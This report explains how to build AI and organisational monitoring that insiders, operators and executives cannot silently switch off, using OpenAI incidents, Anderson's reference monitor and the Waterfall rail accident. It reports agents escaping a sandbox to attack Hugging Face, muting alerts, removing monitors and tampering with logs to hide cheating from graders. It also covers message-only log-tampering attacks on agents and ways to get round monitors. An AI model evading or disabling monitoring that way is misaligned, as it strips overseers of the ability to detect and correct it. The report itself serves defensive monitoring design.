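# How to build monitoring that insiders and the monitored party cannot silently switch off

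## The parts of a monitoring system and who can switch it off

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what a person, an organisation or a machine does, so that somebody else can notice a problem and act on it. Banks record their traders' calls, and hospitals log who opens a patient's file. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) log what people ask their AI systems to do and what the systems then do, and they search those logs for misuse, accidents and behaviour that nobody asked for.

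The main weakness of a monitoring system is that the people it watches can often switch it off, and the people who run it nearly always can. If they can do so without anyone noticing, then even with better detection the monitoring works only on people who are willing to leave it on.

A hypothetical AI company logs every use of its strongest model, including use by the chief executive and other leaders. Some of this use is short questions in a chat window, and some is long runs by AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal by operating software tools over many steps with little human involvement. Engineers, executives and agents all send their requests through the same gateway server, where the logging begins.

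### The monitoring chain

The monitoring chain has six steps between a request and any consequence: collection, transport, storage, analysis, alert and response. Switching monitoring off means something different at each step.

At the collection step, software on the gateway records who sent a request, when, what it contained and what the model did. Collection is off wherever nobody set it up, such as on a test cluster or on a separate copy of the model that the leadership uses. This gap is hard to spot because no working monitor stopped, so there is no change to notice.

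Transport moves the records from the gateway to a separate log store. If something cuts that connection, the gateway may keep answering requests even though the records no longer reach the store. Someone can switch off storage by erasing or editing the records, or by letting them expire before anyone reads them.

The next part is analysis, in which a program, often an AI model itself, reads the records and flags the worrying ones. Someone can stop that program or narrow what it reads, and the store of records will still fill up every day and appear to be working. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a version of this problem in July 2026, when its models broke out of an isolated environment during tests of their hacking skill and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the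 company already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Those monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The records survived, and after reviewing them OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the monitors would have done, since OpenAI had improved them using hindsight from the same incident. It still suggests that the main problem was leaving the tests unmonitored, rather than the monitors being unable to detect the behavior.

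An alert carries the finding to a person, and someone can mute it by raising the threshold or removing a recipient. Alerts can also fail when nobody has muted them. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on that server on 5 July did not know about the message board.

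Response is the sixth and last step, in which somebody suspends an account or stops a run. It is off when people do not act on an alert, even if they investigate it. On 27 June a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research network, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The first five steps had worked, but nobody intervened at the sixth. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began two weeks later. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

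OpenAI describes oversights and misjudgements here, not sabotage. But someone who wanted to silence the monitoring could use the same gaps and afterwards claim it was an oversight.

### Three kinds of people

The monitored party is the person, organisation or AI system whose actions the monitoring records. In the example, this is anyone who sends a request, including agents. The operator, here the security team and its administrators, runs the monitoring day to day. The superior has authority over the operator. In the example, this is the chief executive, who is also a monitored party because they use the model.

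An engineer who wants to escape the log has no right to change it, so they must find a flaw in it or a route that it does not cover. An administrator's job includes restarting collectors, deleting old records and silencing false alarms, so misuse can pass for maintenance. The chief executive may not even know how to log in to the store, but can order someone to switch off the monitoring, cut its budget, or introduce a policy that excludes the leadership's conversations.

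A defence that works well against one of them may therefore do nothing against another. Strict permissions on the log store stop the engineer from reaching the records, but not the administrator, who grants the permissions. Requiring two administrators to approve any deletion stops one rogue administrator, but does little about a chief executive who can order both of them to approve it. A copy of the log held by an outside organisation would keep past records safe from all three, but nobody would be obliged to read them, and the copy would miss any activity that went through a route with no collector.

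Conversely, a rule that only the board may end the logging is aimed at the chief executive and gives no protection against an agent that finds a technical flaw in the gateway. Anyone who claims that a monitoring system is secure has to say who or what it is secure against and which step of the chain the claim covers.

### Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

A monitor is tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter or switch off. It is tamper-evident if altering it or switching it off leaves a trace that others can find. A safe is tamper-resistant, while a wax seal on a letter is tamper-evident because anyone can break it, but the recipient will see that it was broken.

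Resistance to tampering can work. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. However, the models, like the engineer, had no legitimate power over those logs.

A monitoring system can only partly resist operators and superiors. Software needs updates, disks fill up and collectors crash, so somebody must be able to stop the logging for a while, and whoever has that power can misuse it. The company also owns the machines, and a chief executive who controls the building, the staff and the budget will probably be able to stop the logging eventually if determined to do so.

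Ensuring that a shutdown leaves evidence is easier than preventing it. The chief executive may still be able to end the logging, but the board or an outside auditor would find out and could ask why. This removes most of the reason to switch off the logging for someone who wants to use the model in secret. The realistic aim is therefore often the weaker guarantee that nobody can switch monitoring off *silently*.

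A trace of tampering is useful only under three conditions. First, the person who caused it must be unable to alter or delete it. In a hash-chained log, for example, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, but this exposes a rewrite by the log's owner only if an outsider has kept an earlier fingerprint. Second, someone must check the trace and be free to act on it. Third, accidental logging failures must be rare, because if they happen every other week, nobody will question another gap.

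People can also notice missing records only if they know how many to expect. For example, if the bills for computing time imply 10,000 requests in a day and the store holds 9,600 records, someone can ask about the missing 400. Without that independent count, nobody could tell from the store that a route never had a collector.

Evidence of tampering also comes only after the fact. If an agent can break into another company within days, a trace that an auditor finds next quarter comes too late to protect that company. Tamper resistance is still worth building where the harm would be quick or hard to undo.

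### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has had a demanding standard for resistance since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a specialist panel's conclusions on how to make that safe. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and uses it to subvert the controls.

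The panel proposed a reference monitor. Each time a program tries to access data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, then allows or refuses it. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing.

A reference monitor permits or refuses requests, whereas the company in the example wants a record of them. A gateway that no request can bypass is the right place to both control and log requests. Anderson's requirements apply to it fairly directly.

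*It cannot be tampered with.* Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), meant changes made by hand as well as by program. In the example, neither a cleverly worded request from an agent nor an administrator at a keyboard may alter what the gateway logs. At a minimum, the logging code must run with privileges that the agent lacks. Some current products do not meet this requirement. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four agents and found that in all of them the control over file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who subverts that code therefore already has the same privileges as the control. They proposed that designers treat the model as an untrusted user and have the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, guard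 against it. The four agents were open-source assistants that people run on their own machines, so the finding does not measure what AI companies do internally.

*The monitor is always invoked.* Organisations give up this requirement most easily, through a series of exemptions that each seem reasonable. Anderson reasoned that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. When OpenAI ran its hacking tests without chain-of-thought monitors, it relied more heavily on the isolated environment around them. OpenAI had tested that environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Exempting the chief executive's account makes the chief executive a part of the security system that engineers cannot inspect.

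*It is small enough to verify.* By "small" Anderson meant that someone could prove the mechanism correct. He gave GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer, as a cautionary example. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirement, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. Anderson also did not accept trial attacks as a substitute for proof, because they can expose a flaw but cannot show that a system is secure.

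The full monitoring chain in the example cannot pass this test, especially if a large AI model does the analysis. It makes sense to apply the requirement only to a part that can meet it, a short piece of code on the gateway that copies each request to the store. The analysis can then be large and fallible, because someone can rerun it later on intact records, as OpenAI did.

Anderson stated plainly that the concept assumes the system correctly identifies each user, the premises and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. If an executive works through an assistant's account, even a flawless log will record the executive's actions under the assistant's name. A larger gap for this report is that the reference monitor enforces whatever list of permissions an outside authority gives it, so a superior who controls the list doesn't need to tamper with anything. The concept also doesn't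 cover the last two steps of the chain, where people decide whether to pass on a warning and what to do about it.

### Why AI raises the stakes

AI systems can now be insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust in potentially harmful ways, and applies the same definition to AI. It argues that insiders are dangerous because they have legitimate access, understand the organisation and its security, and may have authority over others. An agent that works across a company's systems has this access from its first day and can learn about the organisation and its security as it works.

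The monitored party can also be many agents acting together. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Few organisations have planned for several hundred insiders attacking their controls in the same week. Axios reports that agents were also able to read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI's own network, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Reading a credential brings the monitored party closer to the operator's powers, though it is still a long way from silencing the tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment itself.

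AI can also make it easier for a superior to switch off monitoring. Today, a chief executive who wants to stop the logging needs an administrator to do it and colleagues who keep quiet about the gap. Any of them can refuse, ask questions or tell the board. If AI systems that obey the chief executive do those jobs, that obstacle disappears. This is one reason Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that security at AI companies hold even against senior executives.

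## Placing the monitor outside the monitored party's reach

A monitor is easiest to silence when it runs inside the program it watches. Moving it further away makes it harder to silence, but usually takes more resources and changes what it can record. It can go in roughly four places: the monitored program, the operating system underneath, a separate machine, or a gateway that all activity has to cross.

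Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical AI company leaves an agent to fix software bugs overnight. The agent runs on one of the company's servers, where it opens files and runs tests, and it sends its requests to the model through the gateway.

### The program's own log

In the simplest approach, the agent program adds a line to a log file whenever it receives an instruction or uses a tool. This takes a few lines of code and some disk space. It can produce the most informative record, because the program has the engineer's instruction, the model's working notes and the result of every step.

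Almost everyone involved can stop the logging. The engineer can change the program's settings, an administrator can delete the log file, and an executive can ask for a version that keeps no log. The agent may also be able to edit the file if its tools have write access to it.

Operating systems normally restrict who can alter their logs. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents in May 2026 and found that three (OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot) had no comparable protection, while the fourth, NemoClaw, had only part of it. Most of the agents kept their logs in a simple text file that a malicious add-on could overwrite.

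The researchers then tested whether someone who could only send messages to an agent could tamper with its logs. They gave each attack up to three attempts and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. The attack succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. It failed on Nanobot, perhaps because the researchers had switched on its optional sandbox, which limits the files the agent's tools can reach. Four agents are too few for firm conclusions, but NemoClaw's result suggests that partially protecting a log may not help much.

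Using a more capable model did not prevent the log tampering. When the researchers repeated the test on IronClaw with three other models, including GPT-5.5, the tampering succeeded every time. They recommended allowing only the runtime to write to the log and keeping the log in tamper-evident or append-only storage.

### The operating system's log

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data. If the kernel records these actions, an agent cannot avoid being recorded by leaving logging code out of its own program. The kernel can also make a log file append-only, so programs can add entries but cannot change old ones.

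The server's administrator can stop this kind of collection, and so can an agent that obtains an administrator's powers. An engineer with an ordinary account cannot, and an executive would need the administrator's help.

The kernel's record is harder to interpret than the program's own log. It might show that the agent opened a customer file at 2:14 a.m. and sent three megabytes to an outside address. It would not show whether the engineer had asked for that or, if the program encrypted the data first, what the data contained.

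Pirch and colleagues used a kernel monitor to judge whether their attacks had worked, since an agent could undo the effects before anyone looked. They built it with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel and slows the machine very little. But such a monitor attaches to one running program and can miss other programs that it starts. It can also miss work inside containers, which are isolated environments that a separate background service launches. The researchers had to extend their monitor to follow both before it covered every combination they tested.

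Skilled staff are therefore likely to be the larger expense. They must set up the monitor on every server, keep it working through updates and pick the few important events out of many routine ones.

### A separate machine

A log on the agent's own server is only as safe as that server. The company can instead send each record, as soon as it is created, to another machine that accepts new records but refuses changes to old ones. Neither the agent nor its server's administrator can then alter records that have arrived, although they may still be able to stop new ones from being sent.

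OpenAI recommended something similar in September 2026, in guidelines on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for tamper-proof transcripts of what agents do, kept for instance in write-once storage, so that investigators can rely on them. The guidelines do not cover models already in use, inside or outside the company, so a developer could follow them fully and still keep its executives' conversations with a model in an editable log.

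The people who run the log machine can still switch off collection there. If they also run the agent's server, adding the second machine doesn't increase the number of people who must cooperate to silence the monitoring. With separate teams and separate passwords, an administrator needs an accomplice, but a chief executive can still silence the monitoring by giving two orders instead of one.

A separate log machine stores only what the sender forwards, so if the agent's program writes a false entry, the log machine will preserve it. The machine protects past records well, but it does little to ensure that they were complete or true when it received them.

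The costs include storage, network capacity and the staff to keep the two systems apart. There is also a risk to privacy. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents' logs may contain sensitive user data, so a company has to limit both what it records and who may read it. These limits matter more once the records from hundreds of servers are stored in one place.

### A gateway that all activity must cross

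A company can also collect records at a point the monitored party must pass through to do its work. The overnight agent can reach the model only through the gateway, so it cannot bypass the gateway and still get answers. The engineer who launched the agent cannot switch off the collection from their own code either.

The gateway's administrators and their superiors now control collection. A chief executive could order the administrators to stop logging certain accounts, or have someone set up a private copy of the model behind a different gateway. Placing the monitor at the gateway protects less against a superior than against an engineer or an agent, because a superior can create a route that bypasses the monitor.

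A monitor in one shared layer is also easier to maintain than a separate monitor in every program. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI built Control Room, its system for halting research jobs, into the layer that runs the models because the jobs' own code is decentralised and changes often. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that only keeps records.

A gateway to an AI model can record full requests and answers because they pass through it. If the company runs the model itself, it can also record the model's working notes. The gateway misses anything the agent's tools do on the server without reporting it back to the model. A monitor on the network connection would catch some of that, but if the traffic is encrypted, it may show little more than where the data went and how much there was.

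It is hard to guarantee that a gateway records all activity. Pirch and colleagues argue that controls on outgoing data must apply equally to web browsing, messaging, email, commands and add-ons, because an attacker blocked on one channel can switch to another. Of the four agents, only NemoClaw filtered network traffic this broadly, yet all four sent messages to people they were not authorised to contact. A company should therefore test whether activity can bypass the gateway before relying on its log as a complete record.

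A gateway failure can also interrupt everyone's work, and analysing the gateway's records can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of inference compute, the computing power used to run the monitored models. That covers automated detectors that check every token (the small units of text in which a model writes) and more powerful AI investigators that follow up on suspicious cases. Copying requests to a store should cost far less, so a company that cannot afford to analyse everything can still afford to record everything.

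Keeping more than one of these logs often makes sense. The gateway's log gives an independent count of the agent's requests, and the agent's own log helps explain them, though nobody should trust it alone.

Wherever the monitor sits, a model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of the working notes it writes, and then even a perfectly protected log would contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI says its advanced models have gained more control over what these notes reveal, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site. To avoid teaching models to hide their intentions, the company does not lower a model's reward when a monitor flags something in training. Its first layer of detectors also analyses patterns in the model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI is still evaluating whether those detectors can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends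 a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer for review.

### Monitoring by default

None of this helps with a job that has no monitor. If engineers must add monitoring to every job themselves, some will forget or copy an old script that lacks it, and a few may leave it out deliberately.

Suppose the company runs 5,000 jobs in a month and 2% of them, or 100 jobs, run without monitoring. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across jobs and the monitor detects 90% of it in the jobs it covers, the company detects 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, of the total. Improving the monitor's detection rate to 99% raises this to about 97%, and a perfect monitor would raise it only to 98%.

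However, misbehaviour is probably not spread evenly. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 jobs involve misuse. If chance decides which jobs go unmonitored, about one of the 50 will escape monitoring. But if the people or agents responsible can choose to launch without monitoring, all 50 could be among the 100 unmonitored jobs, and the company would detect none of them despite 98% coverage. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of protection when the monitored party decides which jobs to leave out.

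It is better to have monitoring on by default, in the service that launches jobs or at the gateway, than to rely on engineers to turn it on, because a forgotten setting leaves no record. An engineer with a good reason to run without monitoring can apply for an exemption, which records a name, a reason and an end date.

The company also needs a registry that lists every job, its owner and the monitor that covers it. OpenAI's Control Room partly serves this purpose. Raj reports that each research job involving agents gets an ID and must have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.

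People can also leave a job out of the registry, so someone has to search regularly for unregistered jobs. They should do this by comparing the registry with evidence that the job's owner cannot edit, such as the list of programs running on each server or the bill for computing time. If a running job is not in the registry, its owner should explain why. A running job that is registered but has produced no records may have a broken or missing monitor.

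How often to search depends on how long jobs last. If an unregistered job runs for three days and starts at a random time, a weekly search has a three in seven chance of finding it while it runs, and a daily search is certain to take place at least once during the job. Jobs that last only minutes will usually start and finish between searches, so past bills and gateway records are a better place to look for them.

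Searching only the known servers would also miss a private copy of the model that the leadership runs elsewhere. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so purchase records and power use can help reveal such a copy, as can records of who copied the model's files. Someone who does not report to the leadership should do this search.

### OpenAI's gaps in July and October 2026

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in evaluations that tested hacking skill with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's misalignment monitors, which look for models acting against their developers' intentions, were not active in these evaluations, although such tests would seem an obvious candidate for monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. This approach relies on people correctly judging in advance which workloads are dangerous.

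OpenAI has since based the requirement on the model's capability. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the stronger Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. This is a better rule because it is easier to check which model a job uses than to estimate how risky the job is. By November the company was monitoring its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

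Coverage figures depend heavily on what people count. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported an earlier claim by OpenAI that less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal coding agents was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. In October, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was within the scope of monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of traffic, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. A company that claims nearly complete coverage should therefore say what its figure is a percentage of.

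Coverage can also differ between steps of the monitoring chain. According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, but has turned off staff alerts for that traffic because of too many false alarms. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Monitored traffic may therefore give investigators useful evidence later without prompting anyone to step in at the time.

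In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing coding work had muted alerts or removed a monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, the agent was still monitored, but the software it launched was not. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforces monitoring on workloads that its agents launch, and said it was working to close the gap.

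Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two further remedies. The first is an update to Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that OpenAI requires for all internal use of Codex, so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, so the update mostly makes a general instruction more specific. It should help in cases that resemble the known ones, but it still depends on an AI model recognising that a code change would weaken the monitoring.

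The second remedy, which is still a plan, is to require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. This is probably the stronger remedy because nobody has to work out what an agent intended. It applies equally to jobs that an agent launched, an engineer set up carelessly or someone deliberately hid. Its value will depend on whether OpenAI checks that the monitor is running or only that the paperwork exists.

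OpenAI said it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for why the agents did this. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a specific tendency to evade it. To find out, the company plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

Clearer instructions may solve most of the problem if the agents misunderstood the old ones, but agents that tend to evade monitoring may well find a way to reinterpret the new ones too. A monitor that agents have no permission to change would help in both cases, so OpenAI does not need to know which explanation is right before it moves its monitors out of the agents' reach.

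## Stopping the activity when monitoring stops

Even a monitor that nobody can tamper with will sometimes stop, and it then matters whether the monitored activity continues. In a fail-open system, the gateway keeps answering requests while the log store is down, so anyone who can break the log can use the model unrecorded. In a fail-closed system, the gateway stops answering too, so someone who wants to use the model in secret gains nothing by breaking the log.

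### Permission that runs out

The strictest version works one request at a time. The gateway sends a copy of each request to the log store, which saves it and returns a receipt. The gateway passes the request to the model only after the receipt arrives. It also holds back the model's answer until the store confirms that it has saved a copy.

Waiting for receipts slows down every request, so the company may prefer a short-lived permit. The store might issue the gateway a 30-second permit and renew it as long as records keep arriving. If the store fails or someone cuts the connection, the permit expires and the gateway closes. Until then, requests can go through unrecorded. At 10,000 requests a day, or about seven a minute, that could be three or four requests.

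In both versions, the gateway stops unless something permits it to continue. A system that runs until someone tells it to stop is weaker, because the order may be lost or never sent. OpenAI had this problem in September 2026, when a research model got around the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

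Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, applies the fail-closed principle to research. Raj reports that a model produces output for a job only if a central service confirms that the job still has permission, and that the system refuses all requests if the service is unavailable. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, adds that the system already covered research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. This is OpenAI's own account, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms.

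A complete design would stop a job if it lost either the monitor watching that job or a service like Control Room. Operators and superiors can then no longer let the log break and blame a fault. To keep the job running without the log, they have to have the gateway's software deliberately changed so that it no longer waits for a receipt, which is easier to detect and harder to explain.

### Existing rules for logging failures

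Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers logging failures. When logging fails, an organisation must alert people it has named, within a time it has set, and then take any further actions it has chosen (CSF Tools, *AU-5*). NIST's examples of those actions are overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down or no longer generating records (STIGViewer, *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*). The guidance also lets organisations do nothing beyond sending the alert, according to Open Security Architecture, which republishes the controls.

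An organisation can therefore comply with AU-5 and still run a fail-open system. A stricter addition, AU-5(4), requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a limited mode of operation unless the organisation has another way to keep logging. But the organisation still decides which failures trigger this requirement, according to the wording in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*.

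Windows has a much blunter fail-closed setting, which halts the whole computer if it can't write to its security log. Microsoft's reference page, *Audit*, explains that some security certifications require a system to prevent any event that it should log but can't. The halt usually happens because the log is full and the computer isn't allowed to overwrite it. To recover, someone must sign in, clear the log and reset the setting. Until then, only administrators can log on, according to *Audit*, a page from the security company Tenable.

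This restricts ordinary users but gives administrators a lot of power. Archiving the log before clearing it is optional, so the recovery procedure can destroy the evidence that the halt was meant to protect. An administrator can also switch the setting off. Windows always logs that change, as Microsoft's *4906(S): The CrashOnAuditFail value has changed* explains, but the entry is safe only if a copy is kept where the administrator can't alter or delete it.

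### Heartbeats

A gateway that waits for receipts will quickly detect a log store failure. Many other monitors have no such regular exchange. If a collector on a server reports only suspicious events, its silence could mean that nothing suspicious is happening or that someone has stopped it. To distinguish the two, the collector can send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. A separate machine must raise the alarm if the signals stop, because a stopped collector cannot.

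Suppose each collector sends a beat every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of beats at random. That is 8,640 beats a day, so an alarm on every missed beat would cause about 86 false alarms a day per machine. The company instead sets the alarm to go off after three misses in a row, about 30 seconds after someone stops the collector.

A false alarm now requires one beat to arrive and the next three to get lost. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.01³, or about one in 1.01 million beats, so each machine raises one false alarm every 117 days. That would be no trouble for a company with one server, but a company with 10,000 would get about 86 false alarms a day.

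Each extra miss required makes a false alarm 100 times rarer, so requiring five misses instead of three makes it 10,000 times rarer. The fleet of 10,000 servers would then produce one false alarm in about 117 days. Detection would take about 50 seconds instead of 30, which seems well worth it unless the monitored party can do serious harm in the extra 20 seconds.

However, this calculation assumes that losses are independent, and real losses tend to cluster. A server that takes a minute to restart misses about six beats in a row. If each of the 10,000 servers restarts once a month, the company gets about 333 false alarms a day, whether the threshold is three missed beats or five. A single broken network switch could block the beats from hundreds of servers at once. Engineers should therefore measure how long real gaps last before they choose a threshold, because the average loss rate is a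 poor guide to gap length.

Waiting longer would avoid many of these alarms but would also delay the real ones. It is usually better for servers to announce planned restarts and for the receiving machine to group silences that have the same cause. Both measures could hide the actions of someone who stops a collector during a restart or a network failure. The receiving machine should therefore check afterwards that every collector has come back, and raise an alarm about any server that is working again without one.

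### The Waterfall accident

A heartbeat proves only that something is sending it. The part of the collector that sends heartbeats may keep running after the part that records events has crashed. In a rail accident in the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), a safety signal likewise continued when the condition it was supposed to confirm no longer held.

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition.

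The train had a dead-man pedal for this situation. The driver had to hold it in a middle position with his feet, and too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. But the driver weighed about 118 kg. In tests, volunteers of his height and weight pretended to be unconscious, and the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in place. According to Research Data Australia, a catalogue of research data and archives, the Special Commission of Inquiry into the accident also found that the pedal had stayed in position after the driver collapsed.

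The pedal measured pressure, a passive signal that both an alert driver and an unconscious one can supply. Holding the pedal also took less force than setting it. On the trains that investigators measured, setting it took 84 to 96 newtons, but it released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, one of its instructors warned that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1991 that this could in theory happen, but only with a driver heavier than 115 kg. Several risk assessments followed, but nobody fixed the pedal. Routine inspections would not have revealed the weakness. In the only test procedure investigators could identify, an engineer pressed the pedal to see whether a light came on. This confirmed that the pedal could detect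 a foot, but did not test whether it would stop a train if the driver was unconscious.

A signal that a person can give by accident is also easy to fake. The investigators examined 29 other carriages, and all of them had wear marks suggesting that people had wedged the pedal in place. The investigators thought some drivers had probably done this deliberately, but had no evidence that the driver in the accident ever had.

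Two other forms of monitoring failed on the same train. The guard could have applied the brakes, but nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. The train also carried two data loggers that nobody had ever switched on. If the authority had reviewed such data, it might have seen that at least 37% of trains broke the speed limit that January on the stretch leading to the curve.

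### Asking for a fresh answer

Some other trains in the state had vigilance control, which requires the driver to respond to the system or carry out certain driving tasks, neither of which an unconscious driver can do. If the driver does neither for a while, the system shows a light, then sounds a warning and finally applies the brakes.

A study for the Special Commission concluded that vigilance control of the kind on some intercity trains would have prevented the accident. The margin would have been small, because the train overturned only about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. The NSW Ministry of Transport warned that on other stretches a train could overturn before even the fastest vigilance system finished its cycle, so vigilance control could not fully replace the pedal. The Commission recommended at least two independent engineering defences on every train, according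 to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) from ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator.

Computers can use a similar method called challenge and response. For each check, an outside checker sends the collector a new random number. The collector combines this number with a secret key and a fingerprint of its latest log entry, and sends back the result. Nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer, because that answer was computed from a different number. If the collector has stopped writing to the log, the fingerprint will be out of date.

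However, anyone who has the key could write a program that gives correct answers while the collector misses most of what happens. A better challenge tests the monitoring chain itself by having the checker send an ordinary-looking request through the gateway and then look for it in the log store. Some tests can imitate misuse to show whether the analysis flags it and an alert reaches a person. Only the checker should be able to tell which requests are tests.

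How well this works depends on what is missing from the log. If someone makes the gateway drop a random 5% of records and the checker sends 60 tests a day, there is a 95% chance that at least one test will go missing on the first day. But if someone drops only the chief executive's conversations, tests from other accounts will pass every day. The checker therefore needs to send tests through the accounts and routes that people have the most reason to hide, including the leadership's.

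### Outages and exemptions

The main objection to fail-closed systems is that they turn small faults into outages. Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a Windows machine to shut down by flooding its security log, and that the abrupt halt could irreparably damage data. Microsoft also describes computers running Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008 R2 that crashed without an attack when the log filled up, even though their administrators had turned on automatic backup of full logs.

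Microsoft leaves the setting off by default, and a recommended configuration from Tenable keeps it off. An older Tenable configuration for Windows Server 2003 left it unset because enabling it could cause unplanned failures. These choices suggest that many organisations would rather lose some records than have their computers crash. They are weaker evidence against fail-closed design in general, because the Windows setting makes everything a computer does depend on a single log.

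Outages also create pressure for exemptions. If the gateway closes twice a month, teams with deadlines will ask for a way around it, and leadership may well be the first to get one. Someone who wants unlogged access could cause outages on purpose until the company abandons the rule.

One answer is to add a second log store. A single store that is down 1% of the time would close the gateway for about 88 hours a year. If the gateway can use either of two stores, and each is down 1% of the time independently of the other, both will be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. The benefit is much smaller if a single event, such as a faulty software update, can stop both. The company can also limit how much each account may write to the log, so that a person who floods it loses only their own access.

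Another option is to shut down in stages. When logging fails, the gateway could immediately cut off agents that use tools but allow short chats for another ten minutes, while it keeps the records on its own disk. Refusing further requests also does less damage than halting a computer, because the program that sent them can still save its work. The company should decide which uses to allow during an outage by how much harm they could do, not by who is asking. Otherwise, anyone who wants to avoid the log will try to qualify for the most lenient treatment.

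Some exemptions will still be necessary, for example while engineers replace a log store over a weekend. These should be visible to people who might object, and the gateway should end them automatically so that an extension needs a new decision. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-5 Response to Audit Processing Failures* allows a system to stop generating records only if the university's information security office approves. That at least takes the decision away from the person who runs the system. An emergency override should also leave a record and expire, even if there is no time for the usual approval.

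### Where monitoring should fail open

Some activities are more dangerous to stop than to leave unrecorded. A ventilator should keep running even if its log is full, because the patient could die within minutes if it stopped. A security rule for Apple's macOS, in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, requires a computer to shut down when logging fails, but makes an exception when availability is "an overriding concern".

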